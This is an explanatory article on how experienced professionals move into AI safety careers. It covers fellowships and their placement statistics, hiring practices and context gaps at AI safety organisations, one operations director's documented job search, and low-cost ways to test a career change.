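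Most MATS fellows are nevertheless young, with a median age of 27, according to its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd thought the oldest fellow in a recent round was between 55 and 60. About 15 per cent already had a PhD, while 20 per cent had not finished a first degree. MATS was also considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which might suit experienced scientists better than 12 weeks among much younger fellows.

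Astra is more explicit about wanting experienced people, at least in strategy and governance. Constellation named mid-career professionals from policy, national security, law, academia and the AI industry as one of three groups it planned to select from. However, these professionals needed "meaningful prior exposure to AI safety", for example through another fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* also encouraged applicants to include a referee from Constellation's network. A senior diplomat new to the field could therefore need to complete another fellowship and make contacts in that network to have a good chance of selection.

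When Anthropic announced its Fellows programme in 2024, it aimed to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research. By 2026 the programme was inviting promising technical people regardless of previous experience, so established engineers now compete with less experienced applicants. Kidd believed that about 2 per cent of applicants got in. The range of subjects has also grown from AI safety to include security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

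Some experienced people join a programme as staff instead. Cameron Holmes, the product director from finance, did this at MATS. Other research managers at MATS include a former analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, who had taken courses with BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, and a researcher who had spent 12 years at Google. In these jobs, they use their experience of managing projects and people, and earn a salary from the first day.

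### Help for founders and policy specialists

In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start an organisation or build up the field. It is open to generalists and pays the same stipend as research. High Impact Professionals runs a version of its course for founders, which introduces them to other founders and to incubators (organisations that give new projects advice and often money). Catalyze Impact is one such incubator for AI safety. Constellation also has an incubator, but recommends it for people who already have a strong proposal and full-time experience in AI safety.

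Kidd named two alternatives to MATS that focus more deeply on governance: the Horizon Fellowship, which is for careers in US policy, and a large programme at the think tank RAND. A newer scheme, the *Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, is for specialists who don't intend to leave their jobs. It invited people with at least seven to ten years of experience in fields such as nuclear deterrence, arms control and crisis management. Its first participants were to attend a fully funded week of technical training near San Francisco, followed by monthly online seminars and joint work on policy problems.

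Participants in the Carnegie scheme are meant to return to their employers, so its placement rate would be zero if it worked as intended. An official who goes back to an arms-control department able to question a claim about AI in early-warning systems can probably do more to reduce risk than the same person in a junior job at a think tank. A programme like this should be judged by a different measure, such as whether its participants later changed a policy or stopped a bad purchase.

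### What the programmes report

High Impact Professionals has published a count of its successes several times, and the share of successes has been falling. The 2024 figure comes from its *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*, the next from Manifund's *Impact Accelerator Program*, and the January figure from *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, 2026).

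| When published | People who had moved | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | – | – | 33 per cent |
| Early 2025 | 38 | 143 | 27 per cent |
| January 2026 | 76 | 359 | 21 per cent |
| Mid-2026 | 79 | 359 | 22 per cent |
| Autumn 2026 | 97 | 569 | 17 per cent |

A move can mean founding a charity, starting a company to donate the profits, or joining an organisation in any of the causes that effective altruism favours. Examples of these organisations include the Malaria Consortium, the charity evaluator GiveWell and MATS. A lawyer who wants to work on AI liability therefore can't use the figures to judge how likely that is. High Impact Professionals removed a small number of moves from its 2025 records because they never happened.

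Research fellowships report much higher figures. MATS says that 75 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. In January, Kidd put the share with permanent jobs in the field at 80 per cent of 446 fellows, but he included independent researchers living on grants. Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety, but it doesn't give the size of the cohort.

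Anthropic also gives a figure of over 80 per cent, but this is the share of past fellows who produced a paper. According to Longterm Wiki, over 40 per cent went on to full-time jobs, but the stipend it lists for the fellowship is out of date, so this figure may be too.

None of these results is broken down by experience. The median age of MATS fellows is 27, so the MATS figure mainly describes people at the start of their careers. It would hardly change if every fellow over 45 had failed to find a job.

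Successif reports holding over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, but does not appear to have published how many of them moved into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that alumni of various transition programmes said a meaningful number of people in their cohorts had given up, some of whom had long experience in technology, business or finance. Programme leaders had also advised certain people to look elsewhere, which may have been good advice but would not appear in a list of successes.

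### Why a placement rate is not an effect

The number a participant would like to know is how much a programme improves their chances:

effect = share who moved − share who would have moved anyway

Programmes publish the share of participants who moved, but not the share who would have moved anyway. Of the 569 people on the High Impact Professionals course, 97 moved. If 5 per cent of the 569 would have moved without the course, it caused about 69 of those moves, and if 15 per cent would have, it caused about 12. Both assumptions are plausible, because people who sign up for a course on changing career are more likely than their colleagues to change career.

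This problem is greater for a selective fellowship. MATS picks the few applicants it thinks most likely to do good research, and many of them would have found work in the field within a year or two anyway. Kidd said of the most gifted fellows that "our main job is just to get out of their way". He also observed that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better than those without it, so some of the 75 per cent must reflect skills they already had.

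A low placement rate can be better evidence that a programme works than a high one. Praxis invited debaters who had not asked to change career and might never have thought about AI safety. If two out of 20 moved into the field, the event would probably be the main reason. The same result after a course for people already applying for jobs might have nothing to do with the course.

The comparison also depends on how long participants have had to change jobs. The High Impact Professionals count grew by 210 participants and 18 moves between mid-2026 and autumn. Even if all 18 moves came from the two newest rounds, under 9 per cent of those participants had moved, compared with 22 per cent for the first seven rounds. But the latest round had probably finished only weeks before, and few people can change jobs that fast. The two rounds were also about twice the average size of the earlier ones,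 so the organisers may have admitted people who were less ready to move. A worse job market would also lower the rate. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have to publish the share of each round that had moved after, say, six, 12 and 24 months.

A programme may also help people enter the field sooner, even if they would have entered it anyway, and a placement rate does not measure that benefit. If a programme brought 80 people into the field three months early, the field would gain 20 person-years of work. But someone who checked two years later would find the same share of participants working in the field as of similar people who had not taken part.

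It is also hard to tell how much credit each programme deserves for a career change. The baseball analyst took courses with two organisations before joining MATS, and both could fairly list that move as a success. Jim Chapman, the urban planner, also used several programmes. High Impact Professionals names MATS among the places its participants have gone, so any who went as fellows could later be counted in both programmes' results. One Successif advisee spoke to about 100 people before finding a job. It would be hard to say how much a couple of advice sessions contributed and how much the conversations did, though the adviser may have suggested the conversations.

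#### What alumni can and cannot tell

Programmes can ask participants what would have happened had they not taken part. In an older MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship, though those two words cover a wide range of probabilities. Of the same respondents, 10 per cent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months.

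The people who answer such surveys also tend to be the ones who did well. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, who were mostly engaged and successful, according to the analysis. Successful people may also overrate a programme they enjoyed. A reader of Successif's early report had seen this in management training, where people often said the coaching had changed them but employers struggled to show that they managed any better. An observer raised a similar problem with Probably Good, another careers organisation, doubting that anyone could fully separate the career moves it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

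High Impact Professionals estimated its "counterfactual impact" for 2025 at $2.5 million, but that total includes pledges to donate, and it doesn't help someone judge whether the course will lead to a job.

MATS is in a better position to measure its effect. Like a funder of transition grants, it could compare the people it accepted with those who narrowly missed out, because its research groups already rank applicants and keep waiting lists. Some of those who missed out will have joined Astra or another fellowship, so the comparison would show what MATS adds over the alternatives, which is what an applicant with several options needs to know. A single round would include too few experienced people to say much about them, but with three rounds a year the number would soon grow.

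An applicant can get a more useful figure than a programme's headline success rate by asking how many people with ten or more years in their own profession have taken part, what those people were doing a year later, and whether any had a job offer before they started. If the organiser can describe only one success, the programme may still be good, but the headline rate is a poor guide to the applicant's own chances.

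### Whether fellowships suit established people

A 2026 proposal argues that the main route into the field was built for beginners. An established professional has to resign, take a large pay cut and spend three months on a programme that may not lead to a job. Transition grants help with the money, but only people who have already thought of moving apply for them. The proposal therefore recommends finding people by their track record, as Praxis did, and inviting them to a short event. Those who want to move would get a grant, then help finding a job or a co-founder who knows the field.

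These programmes mean a pay cut for some experienced entrants but not all. An engineer on $300,000 a year would give up about $50,000 to spend 12 weeks at MATS. But Anthropic's London stipend is £2,310 a week, the equivalent of about £120,000 a year, which is twice what the Alan Turing Institute pays a senior research associate. For many academics and officials, the bigger obstacles are the lack of a job afterwards and the need to live in Berkeley or London. Free housing for one person doesn't cover the rent on a family home. Someone who can take three months' unpaid leave avoids much of the risk, but a partner in a law firm may lose clients permanently.

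When asked in the 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 MATS alumni named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. An experienced manager may not need the skills, and could make the connections in a weekend at Lateral. But a mentor who has supervised the manager for 12 weeks can tell an employer how they handle a difficult project, which a speaker who met them over dinner can't do. Several people involved in hiring told the interviewers in 2026 that they looked for participation in known programmes, so having the programme on a CV may help even if the fellow learned little.

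The complaint is therefore strongest for people whose work is easy to judge without a fellowship. A security engineer can point to running systems, and an employer can check a finance director's references in an afternoon. But a physicist who wants to lead alignment research has no record in the new subject and needs time with someone who can assess their work.

Recruiting people by their public record would also miss good candidates. Debaters have rankings and mathematicians have papers and prizes, but a good head of operations has almost no public record, because the main sign of success in that job is that nothing went wrong. If organisers search only in fields with public rankings, they will find more people who are good at public competition and miss many of the managers whom employers say they need.

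A sceptical reader of the proposal thought some friction was worth keeping because it shows who is committed, though he acknowledged that family responsibilities can stop people however much they care. He doubted that organisers could tell before an event who shared the field's concerns, and thought they should understand what purpose the existing obstacles serve before removing them. He also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt a bad strategy. He expected the main benefit of an event like Praxis to come from its ideas spreading among participants' friends, rather than from the few people it recruited.

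The sceptic is right that commitment matters, but how a programme tests it matters too. Six weeks of evening homework takes everyone roughly the same few hours, and people who are only curious will tend to drop out. Requiring people to resign first, like requiring unpaid work, mostly tests whether they have savings. High Impact Professionals and the Carnegie scheme both ask for effort while letting people keep their salaries, which seems a better filter than either a free weekend or having to resign.

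The deeper disagreement is about what newcomers should learn. The proposal recommends covering several risks briefly, such as loss of control and engineered diseases, because different dangers persuade different people. It would leave out the field's internal disputes, on the grounds that motivated people can study them later. The sceptic agreed that a short event should aim to spark interest, but doubted that most people could master these disputes later without structured help.

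This matters a good deal if the newcomer's next step is a grant and a co-founder. A founder who has heard only one side of the argument about working with frontier labs could choose partners and make public promises before learning why much of the field disagrees. The proposal would supply advisers to guard against this, but advising would take up some of the time that senior people would have given to a fellowship.

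The one good reason the sceptic saw for accepting the risk was that AI may soon be able to improve itself. In that case, he thought the field might reasonably recruit fast and accept some lasting damage to its culture, but he wanted it to choose this knowingly. The stakes also rise at each step. If a debater loses interest after Praxis, the organisers have lost a weekend. A founder who has misunderstood the problem may already have spent a year's funding and persuaded other people to leave their jobs.

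## Getting hired from outside the field

People who finish a course, grant or fellowship usually still have to apply for a job. Someone planning a project to help experienced outsiders found that the strongest candidates tended to fail at either the first stage or the last. Some were rejected or heard nothing after they first applied. Others were turned down after many hours of tests and interviews, without learning much about why. Many failed early with one employer and late with another.

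### Jobs that nobody advertises

Many senior outsiders never apply because they don't hear about the job. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) suggests that organisations may fill 30 to 50 per cent of paid posts without an open hiring round. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that he had the same impression, but that the share depended heavily on experience. He estimated that over 80 per cent of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with about 20 per cent of junior ones. Both men's figures are guesses and cover effective altruism organisations as well as AI safety ones, but Barnes probably sees more of these vacancies than almost anyone.

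Some of those hidden jobs could not have gone to a stranger. Besides closed rounds, in which a manager asks contacts for names, gergo counted volunteers whose work became paid, contractors an organisation met at a conference and later kept on, and people who raised money for their own projects.

Nearly all the participants in the 2026 study of organisations said or implied that they most often found people through a personal connection. One reason is that an open hiring round takes a lot of staff time. In such a small field, managers may also believe they already know everyone suitable. They are also afraid of having to dismiss someone, because funders may see a dismissal as a sign of bad management.

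Some applicants would like employers to rely on contacts even more. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) says she had applied for about 25 jobs in effective altruism since January, each of which had attracted hundreds of applicants. She thought most of these jobs were straightforward enough that a manager could interview a few people from a professional network or a talent directory and make an offer. A hiring manager replied that networks reflect merit but also a preference for "people like us", whereas anyone can enter an open round. Ball had already worked at an effective altruism organisation, so she would probably be in the network, but under her proposal someone from a bank or a ministry would lose the only route that doesn't require knowing anybody.

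Larger employers seem more open. When Google DeepMind's safety team advertised several roles in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) said they had no single type of person in mind. At least four of the eight entries on the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* page are expressions of interest, including one for a research director. These typically let people put their names forward before there is a specific vacancy, so an outsider can join a pool that might otherwise consist of people the employer already knows.

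### The first five minutes

Candidates for an advertised job may compete with hundreds of others. Accounts of how long employers spend on each application range from 30 seconds to five minutes. At those rates, reading the 670 applications for the special-projects post would take about six to 56 hours.

AI has also made written applications less informative. Hiring managers told the 2026 interviewers about CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one recruiter had phoned applicants who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. Employers who can't trust what people write will rely more on evidence that is hard to invent, such as a referral or a programme they know.

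A senior outsider has few of the signals that AI safety employers look for. The chief operating officer of a hospital group may have managed 2,000 staff and have nothing on her CV that a former AI researcher recognises. Three organisations admitted to the interviewers that they had trouble reading credentials from other fields. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the vocabulary. Someone who matches candidates to jobs had been asked to screen for "taste", "judgment" and a "unique online presence", none of which had an agreed definition. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals mattered.

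Some candidates apply for the wrong jobs because the advertisements are hard to interpret. Five of the interviewees from other fields had seen jobs that seemed to combine all the tasks the organisation had not got round to, and four had seen job titles that mean nothing in their own industry. In the discussion of Marais (2026), *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a reader who had worked in human resources pointed out that a chief of staff sets strategy at some organisations and is essentially an administrative assistant at others.

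Employers rarely explain early rejections, but *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* (gergo, 2026) reprints an email in which one did. It went to applicants who failed early in a hiring round for director of ENAIS, a European network of AI safety groups. According to the email, some candidates had a more impressive record than the sender but no experience of building up the AI safety field, and others probably lacked context and contacts. The strongest candidates tended to have attended several effective altruism conferences and taken courses from organisations such as BlueDot. The decision may have been right, since a director who supports AI safety groups needs to know the field, but it shows that lack of context can outweigh a much stronger career.

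### The context explanation

The person who sent that email had already suggested that experienced people generally fail because they lack context. At conferences, gergo had met dozens of professionals with similar histories. They had taken an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for very competitive jobs, some of them junior to their old ones. Employers rejected them early without saying why, and they began to doubt that they had anything to contribute. One highly skilled person applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and could not understand why. Soon afterwards this person went to an effective altruism conference and told gergo that they now understood.

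The context gergo has in mind covers what each organisation does and how it expects to reduce risk, the main threats, a long list of concepts and books, the best-known people on each side of the debate, and the field's history, including the collapse of FTX. A reader thought the list was too long to be useful to jobseekers, and gergo removed one of the names.

In gergo's view, context matters less in experimental technical research, specialised areas such as information security, communications and operations. It matters more in theoretical research, broad policy and strategy work, building up the field, raising money from funders within it, and middle and upper management. Head of operations, the obvious job for many senior outsiders, belongs on both lists because it involves both operations and management.

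The problem is also worse for senior hires. An organisation can steer a junior recruit, but for a senior job it may choose a less experienced insider over an experienced outsider to avoid arguments about which risks matter most. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, warned that some senior jobs take much longer to prepare for than gergo suggested. Someone from venture capital might make a very good grantmaker, but would first need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches to AI safety and who else was funding them.

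David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, said he cared very much that applicants had thought seriously about AI risk, took fairly short timelines seriously and wanted to have an impact. He did not care whether they knew the field's in-group language, people or events. When gergo suggested that applicants must surely know some of the terms, Kristoffersson replied that they needed to understand the ideas but not the terms for them. For example, an applicant should understand that AI might develop very fast, but need not know the phrase "takeoff speed". He said that using special words where ordinary ones exist makes insiders feel they belong and shuts other people out. He had deliberately tried to hire more widely and thought he might be in a minority.

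A newcomer can grasp the central ideas in much less time than it takes to read everything insiders have read. This matters because good senior managers tend not to have much free time, as *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* points out while accepting gergo's explanation. Asking for months of reading will favour candidates with less demanding jobs.

Barnes gave a simpler explanation for the rejections in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026): good candidates often have excellent credentials but not quite the context and particular skills the job requires. Nick replied that any employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can deliver fastest with the least supervision. By contrast, technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired people who were not a perfect fit and trained them.

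If Nick is right, context often decides between otherwise equal candidates. A candidate who acquires it may be hired ahead of someone else, but the field won't employ more people as a result. Barnes also said that organisations lacked the management capacity to take on more staff. That may well be true, but it ought to count in favour of hiring experienced managers.

### Alignment first or competence first

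Employers disagree about what to look for once they have a manageable number of candidates. In the 2026 study of organisations, some put mission alignment first, because they can teach a committed person about the field but can't easily make someone care about it. Others put competence first, arguing that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects has already shown some commitment, and that testing for more drives away good people. This argument works better for a low-paying policy nonprofit than for a better-paying employer such as METR.

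The difference affects who gets an interview. Here are three invented candidates for the same job as head of finance:

| Candidate | Employer who puts alignment first | Employer who puts competence first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director who has worried about AI for years but knows nobody in the field | Interviews, unless the employer mistakes unfamiliarity for lack of concern | Interviews |
| Finance director who mainly wants an interesting job | Rejects | Interviews |
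| Committed student organiser who has kept a group's accounts | Interviews | Rejects |

If alignment with the mission matters most, the finance director who only wants an interesting job is likely to make worse decisions when the mission is at stake, such as whether to accept a lab's money on certain conditions. If competence matters most, the student organiser is likely to do worse at professional work, such as getting the accounts through an audit. Both could be true, and the right choice would then depend on how often the job involves each kind of work.

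Nobody has tested either prediction properly. The cases of operations staff whose work others had to correct are some evidence for putting competence first. But a few hiring managers have become wary of senior people from outside the community after bad experiences with individual recruits. Neither group of employers knows how the people they rejected would have done.

A reader of Marais gave the best reason for treating time in the AI safety community as evidence of alignment, which is that people who have spent years there are less likely to leave for a better-paid job elsewhere. That seems sensible, but outsiders cannot offer this evidence however strong their convictions, so a fair employer has to look for other signs of commitment.

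### Eight stages in eight months

For operations jobs, employers on both sides of this disagreement relied heavily on work tests. Anyone can do well on these, so employers don't have to decide who belongs. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgment.

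A test helps only if it measures the skills the job requires. One candidate in the sequel took a test that focused on different skills from those in the job description. Experienced candidates also had interviewers who were early in their own careers or relied heavily on AI-written questions. An interviewer who has never managed a budget may not be able to tell an answer based on long experience from one written by a chatbot.

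Even a well-designed hiring test can have a hidden purpose. The Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI, gave candidates for an operations post three tasks that they could not finish in time. The best candidates noticed this and prioritised, according to the rejection email it sent to Jim Chapman, the urban planning consultant. A newcomer who conscientiously tried to finish all three would have done worse.

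One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected fewer stages for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was not familiar with what they had submitted. In-person work trials lasting several days are also difficult for people who have jobs or children, or who would need a visa. One organisation that gergo had heard about flew its final two candidates to its office for a week.

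Seven of the experienced professionals thought this caution had gone too far, and several had heard that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Small organisations have good reason to fear a bad senior hire, but leaving a post empty also has drawbacks, and a rough calculation shows how the two compare.

In a survey that Ball's critics cited, leaders of effective altruism organisations valued their first choice for a senior job above their second by a median of $225,000. Ball noted that only seven people had answered. One commenter took the difference to be about a third of the job's total value, and thought that fraction was probably much too high. If it is right, the second choice does two-thirds as much work per year as the first. An employer who searches for another six months to find someone that good, instead of hiring the second choice now, would make up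 the lost work 18 months from now. If the gap is only 10 per cent, that would take five years, and someone who thinks the next two or three years matter most should be reluctant to keep searching.

The same commenter doubted that employers could identify the best candidate anyway. The SAT, the American university entrance test, has far more questions than any work test and has been refined for decades, yet it can't reliably identify the best student in a large group. An employer who ran the same hiring round five times with different questions might choose three or four different people. This would explain why the same outsiders fail early with one employer and late with another. A sceptical reader of the project for outsiders saw the outsiders' results as a warning sign, because some employers had rejected them on a first impression and others after careful thought. Both explanations are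 possible, but differences between employers' criteria would produce the same pattern even if nothing were wrong with the candidates.

Rejected candidates seldom find out why. Seven interviewees considered the lack of feedback one of the field's main problems, because they could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had worded their application badly or had applied at the wrong time. For example, a chief operating officer might respond to five unexplained rejections by taking a second course on AI, when her real problem was that nobody knew her referees. Hiring managers in AI safety give less weight to praise from the chair of a hospital board than to a few words from a colleague at another organisation in the field.

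### Jim Chapman's search

Chapman's route to a senior operations job is unusually well documented because he recorded how he spent his time. He had degrees in mechanical and civil engineering and 30 years of leadership experience, including 20 as managing principal of a planning consultancy. He had also been executive director of a nonprofit and helped to direct a large university research project. In 2022 his son began telling him about effective altruism and AI risk. By 2023 he was 57, could retire in a year and was tired of only being concerned.

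The table breaks down the 740 hours he spent changing careers between late 2023 and the end of 2024, using his published percentages.

| Activity | Share of time | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and career coaching | 27 per cent | 200 |
| Podcasts, papers and video lectures | 23 per cent | 170 |
| Conferences and about 140 conversations | 18 per cent | 135 |
| Job applications | 11 per cent | 80 |
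| Contract work | 11 per cent | 80 |
| Trying to start an organisation | 10 per cent | 75 |

At first Chapman assumed little of his past would be relevant, because the subject was so different. He applied for analyst jobs with two philanthropic funders. He did not realise until around April 2024 that he could offer the management skills he already had, and he then applied for 19 senior posts such as head of operations and chief of staff. Competition was heavy. The employers who gave him figures reported receiving 130, 170 and 372 applications.

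His two accounts give different totals for 2024. In March 2025 he reported 21 applications, and after he got the job he reported 24. The later figure is probably more complete, because adding the 27 applications he made in the first four months of 2025 gives 51, which matches the 50 rejections he reports plus the job he got.

In 2024 he took five work tests and did one recorded interview. In early 2025 he took seven more tests, for which employers paid him $1,510 for 27 hours of work, and had eight interviews with five organisations. He reached the test stage about as often as before, roughly once in every four or five applications, but got more interviews.

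In the meantime, he had gone to a conference in London on the advice of Successif and heard there about Catalyze Impact's incubator. He was reluctant to apply because he wanted a job rather than a company of his own, but by November he was ready to try it. He was among the roughly one in ten accepted from some 250 applicants. The five-week programme led to paid work for two security companies and to six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of Cadenza Labs, a group that studies dishonesty in language models. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned him down as head of operations but later paid him to draw up its first operations budget.

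When MATS was looking for an operations director, Chapman asked nine people from his new network for advice. They put him in touch with three others with some connection to MATS, including one who had done a similar job there. He had already worked for a week in the two buildings MATS uses. Three of his referees came from the contract work and the incubator, and only one from his career in planning. MATS's two directors knew, or knew of, every AI-related organisation on his CV. He got the job in June 2025.

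Chapman wrote that he already had the core experience and skills he offered MATS before he considered changing career, and that he had not added much to them in over two years. He had gained knowledge of the field's language and history, its organisations, the jobs they offered and the people in them, as well as referees whom MATS was likely to trust. His case therefore fits the context explanation well, but it cannot show how much each part contributed. He might have got the job because of the references alone, or because this vacancy suited him better than the previous 50.

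He did not think everything he did was necessary. He found all three of his referees from the field through the contract work and the attempt to start an organisation, which together took only about 155 of the 740 hours. The 170 hours of podcasts, papers and lectures may have helped him talk to the people who gave him the work. He also had a supportive family, money for travel and no deadline. Without these, many people would have had to stop long before the fiftieth rejection.

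### What candidates can do

Most senior jobs may never appear on a job board, so candidates should spend some of their application time talking to people who do the same job at AI safety organisations. It is better to ask "What work does nobody have time for?" than whether there is a vacancy. The question can lead to a small contract, which lets the organisation see cheaply how the candidate works and gives the candidate a referee. Chapman also ticked the box that allowed employers to share his details with others.

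Someone may read a CV for only 30 seconds, so applicants need to describe experience from other fields in words an outsider will understand. Sofia could replace "led integrated care transformation" with "merged the finance, recruitment and IT of three hospitals without losing any staff". She should put her AI safety work at the top, even if it is only one course and one short contract, and explain in two sentences why she wants this job. If the job title is vague, she could ask what the new person would do in the first three months before spending hours on an application.

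Ben West, who was hiring generalists, advised candidates to show success in the kind of work the job involves, which usually isn't writing. Marais, a freelance web designer who had spent six months trying to enter the field, had done this by redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations without pay. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no confirmed contract. A candidate who can't afford to work for free could remove the confidential details from an old project and present that. Both West and Marais doubted that writing in public, which newcomers are often told to do to show their commitment, was a good use of most people's time.

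Candidates can prepare for questions about context better by understanding one organisation well than by memorising a glossary. They should be able to explain in ordinary words how its work is supposed to reduce risk, what an intelligent critic would say about it, and what they are unsure about themselves. Pretending to be more worried about AI than they are would be a mistake, because they would have to keep pretending once hired.

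Before starting a long hiring process, candidates can ask how many stages there are, how many hours the tests take and whether they are paid. If a timed test looks impossible to finish, they should write down what they are leaving out and why. gergo recommends asking for feedback at the end of an interview, because afterwards most employers send only a standard email. One senior applicant got a full explanation of the skills he lacked and several introductions, but gergo thought this happened in only a minority of cases.

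Newer kinds of employer may also be worth watching. Some lawmakers want independent bodies to audit AI companies, but too few people have the right skills to staff them, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). An experienced auditor or inspector might find it easier to join one of these bodies than an organisation that can fill its posts with people its staff already know.

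### What employers can do

West admitted that asking people he trusts for referrals works well but means he doesn't hire from outside his circle. A manager who recruits this way could still advertise each senior job for two weeks and shortlist at least two strangers. A plain description of the tasks, with a job title that other industries use, would help strangers judge whether to apply.

Employers can avoid confusing context with commitment by scoring context, commitment and competence separately, and by deciding beforehand how much of each the job needs. They can also ask about ideas without using the field's vocabulary. For example, they might ask how the organisation should change its plans if AI progress suddenly became three times faster, rather than asking for a candidate's views on takeoff speeds. Sofia could answer the first question thoughtfully, while someone who had only learned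 the terms might struggle with it.

If nobody at the organisation has done the job, someone who has should help write and mark the test. A retired finance director could do this in an afternoon. The test should cover the main task in the job description, and the final interviewer should read the results. An employer can avoid an eight-month process by fixing the number of stages in advance and making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. One of the 2026 interviewees had seen this work well at large technology companies.

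Feedback doesn't have to take long. The ENAIS email gave everyone the same list of common strengths and reasons for rejection, and several recipients were grateful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, provides two templates that employers could adapt. The sceptical reader objected that it is hard to tell people they are a poor cultural fit without being rude, and that telling them teaches them to hide it. That is a fair objection to some personal feedback, but not to telling all applicants that the successful ones had run a nonprofit's finances or managed a research programme.

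Organisations could also stop repeatedly testing the same people for the same skills. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which candidates took a single national assessment and those who passed could work for any federal agency. AI safety's many employers have different standards, so they would first have to trust one another's judgment. Three or four nonprofits that all need a head of operations could start by sharing one paid work test and, with the candidates' permission, the names of the runners-up.

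## Testing the move in stages and deciding when to stop

Chapman got his job after 50 rejections, but someone else could be rejected as many times and never get one, and for the first year or so the two searches would look much the same. It therefore makes sense to start with tests that take little time or money, move on to more demanding ones only if the results are good, and decide early what would be a reason to stop.

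### Tests in order of cost

| Test | What it costs | What people can find out | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and a part-time course | 30 hours or more, mostly evenings | Whether the subject still interests them once the first alarm has worn off | Whether any employer needs them |
| Weekend project | Two to four days | Whether they like the work as well as the subject | Whether they would like it for years |
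| Skilled volunteering | A few hours a week for some months | Whether an organisation can use their skills | Whether anyone would pay for them |
| Short paid contract | Evenings, or a week or two of holiday | Whether someone will pay, and ask them back | How they would do in a permanent post |
| Leave from work | The salary for those months | What it is like to do the work, or the job search, full-time | How they would cope with no job to return to |
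| Resignation | The salary, and perhaps the old career | How they cope without that safety net | How long the search will take |

A test is useful only if it resembles the job. A finance director who spends a weekend writing an essay about AI risk mostly learns whether she likes writing essays. *How to make career decisions and have impact* points out that someone exploring biology needs very different tests from someone exploring journalism.

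Some weekend projects come closer to real work. AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for people entering the field, gathers its team and volunteers once a year to improve the site. The 2026 event ran from 17 to 20 September in Blackpool, and the team was looking for product managers, designers, developers and people who could do outreach, according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. The application took five minutes. A product manager who went would have spent four days doing familiar work beside people who could later vouch for it.

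Even filling in an application can test whether a path suits someone. *deco's quick takes* describes a software engineer who had 12 months to spend on the move and began applying for a three-month alignment research programme that seemed perfect on paper. While working on the form, the engineer noticed a lack of enthusiasm for reading and writing papers, and realised that building robust systems was more appealing. Finding this out by doing the programme would have taken a quarter of the available time.

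Taking leave and resigning are harder to compare, because many employers don't offer leave. *Not knowing how this ends* describes how a woman left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 without another job. She says she had no mental space to imagine a new one until she had left and rested, so evening courses might not have worked for her. But she was still searching in 2026, and she could not tell whether she lacked expertise, was networking badly, had chosen the wrong direction or was facing strong competition. A few small projects beforehand might have ruled out one or two of these explanations while she still had a salary.

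### A school principal and a web designer

Moneer ran a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in London in evaluation and consulting. During what he called a career sabbatical, he spent about 40 per cent of his time on job applications and work tests and 20 per cent each on networking, study and unpaid consulting, according to his post *To the bat mobile*. His coach advised him to treat the percentages as a rhythm, not targets. His log of actions eventually listed more than 170.

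In November 2024 he offered weekly coaching sessions to the director of an AI safety organisation, drawing on his experience of leading a school. He learned that the director found them valuable and that he loved giving them, and he could later say so with confidence in a job interview. The sessions also led to a seat on the organisation's advisory board. Three months later he volunteered to lead a group on High Impact Professionals' career course, and began to consider jobs in developing talent, which had not been on his list.

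The coaching did not show whether anyone would pay him for such work, and he needed another eight months to find out. In June 2025 a think tank offered him a post as a research manager, but he and the employer agreed that it would not fit with the rest of his life. In July he became an adviser at Successif. He had hosted a conference meet-up with a coach who later became his own adviser at Successif and referred him for the job. It is impossible to say how much the coaching experience and the referral each helped, but he would probably have had neither if he had only sent applications.

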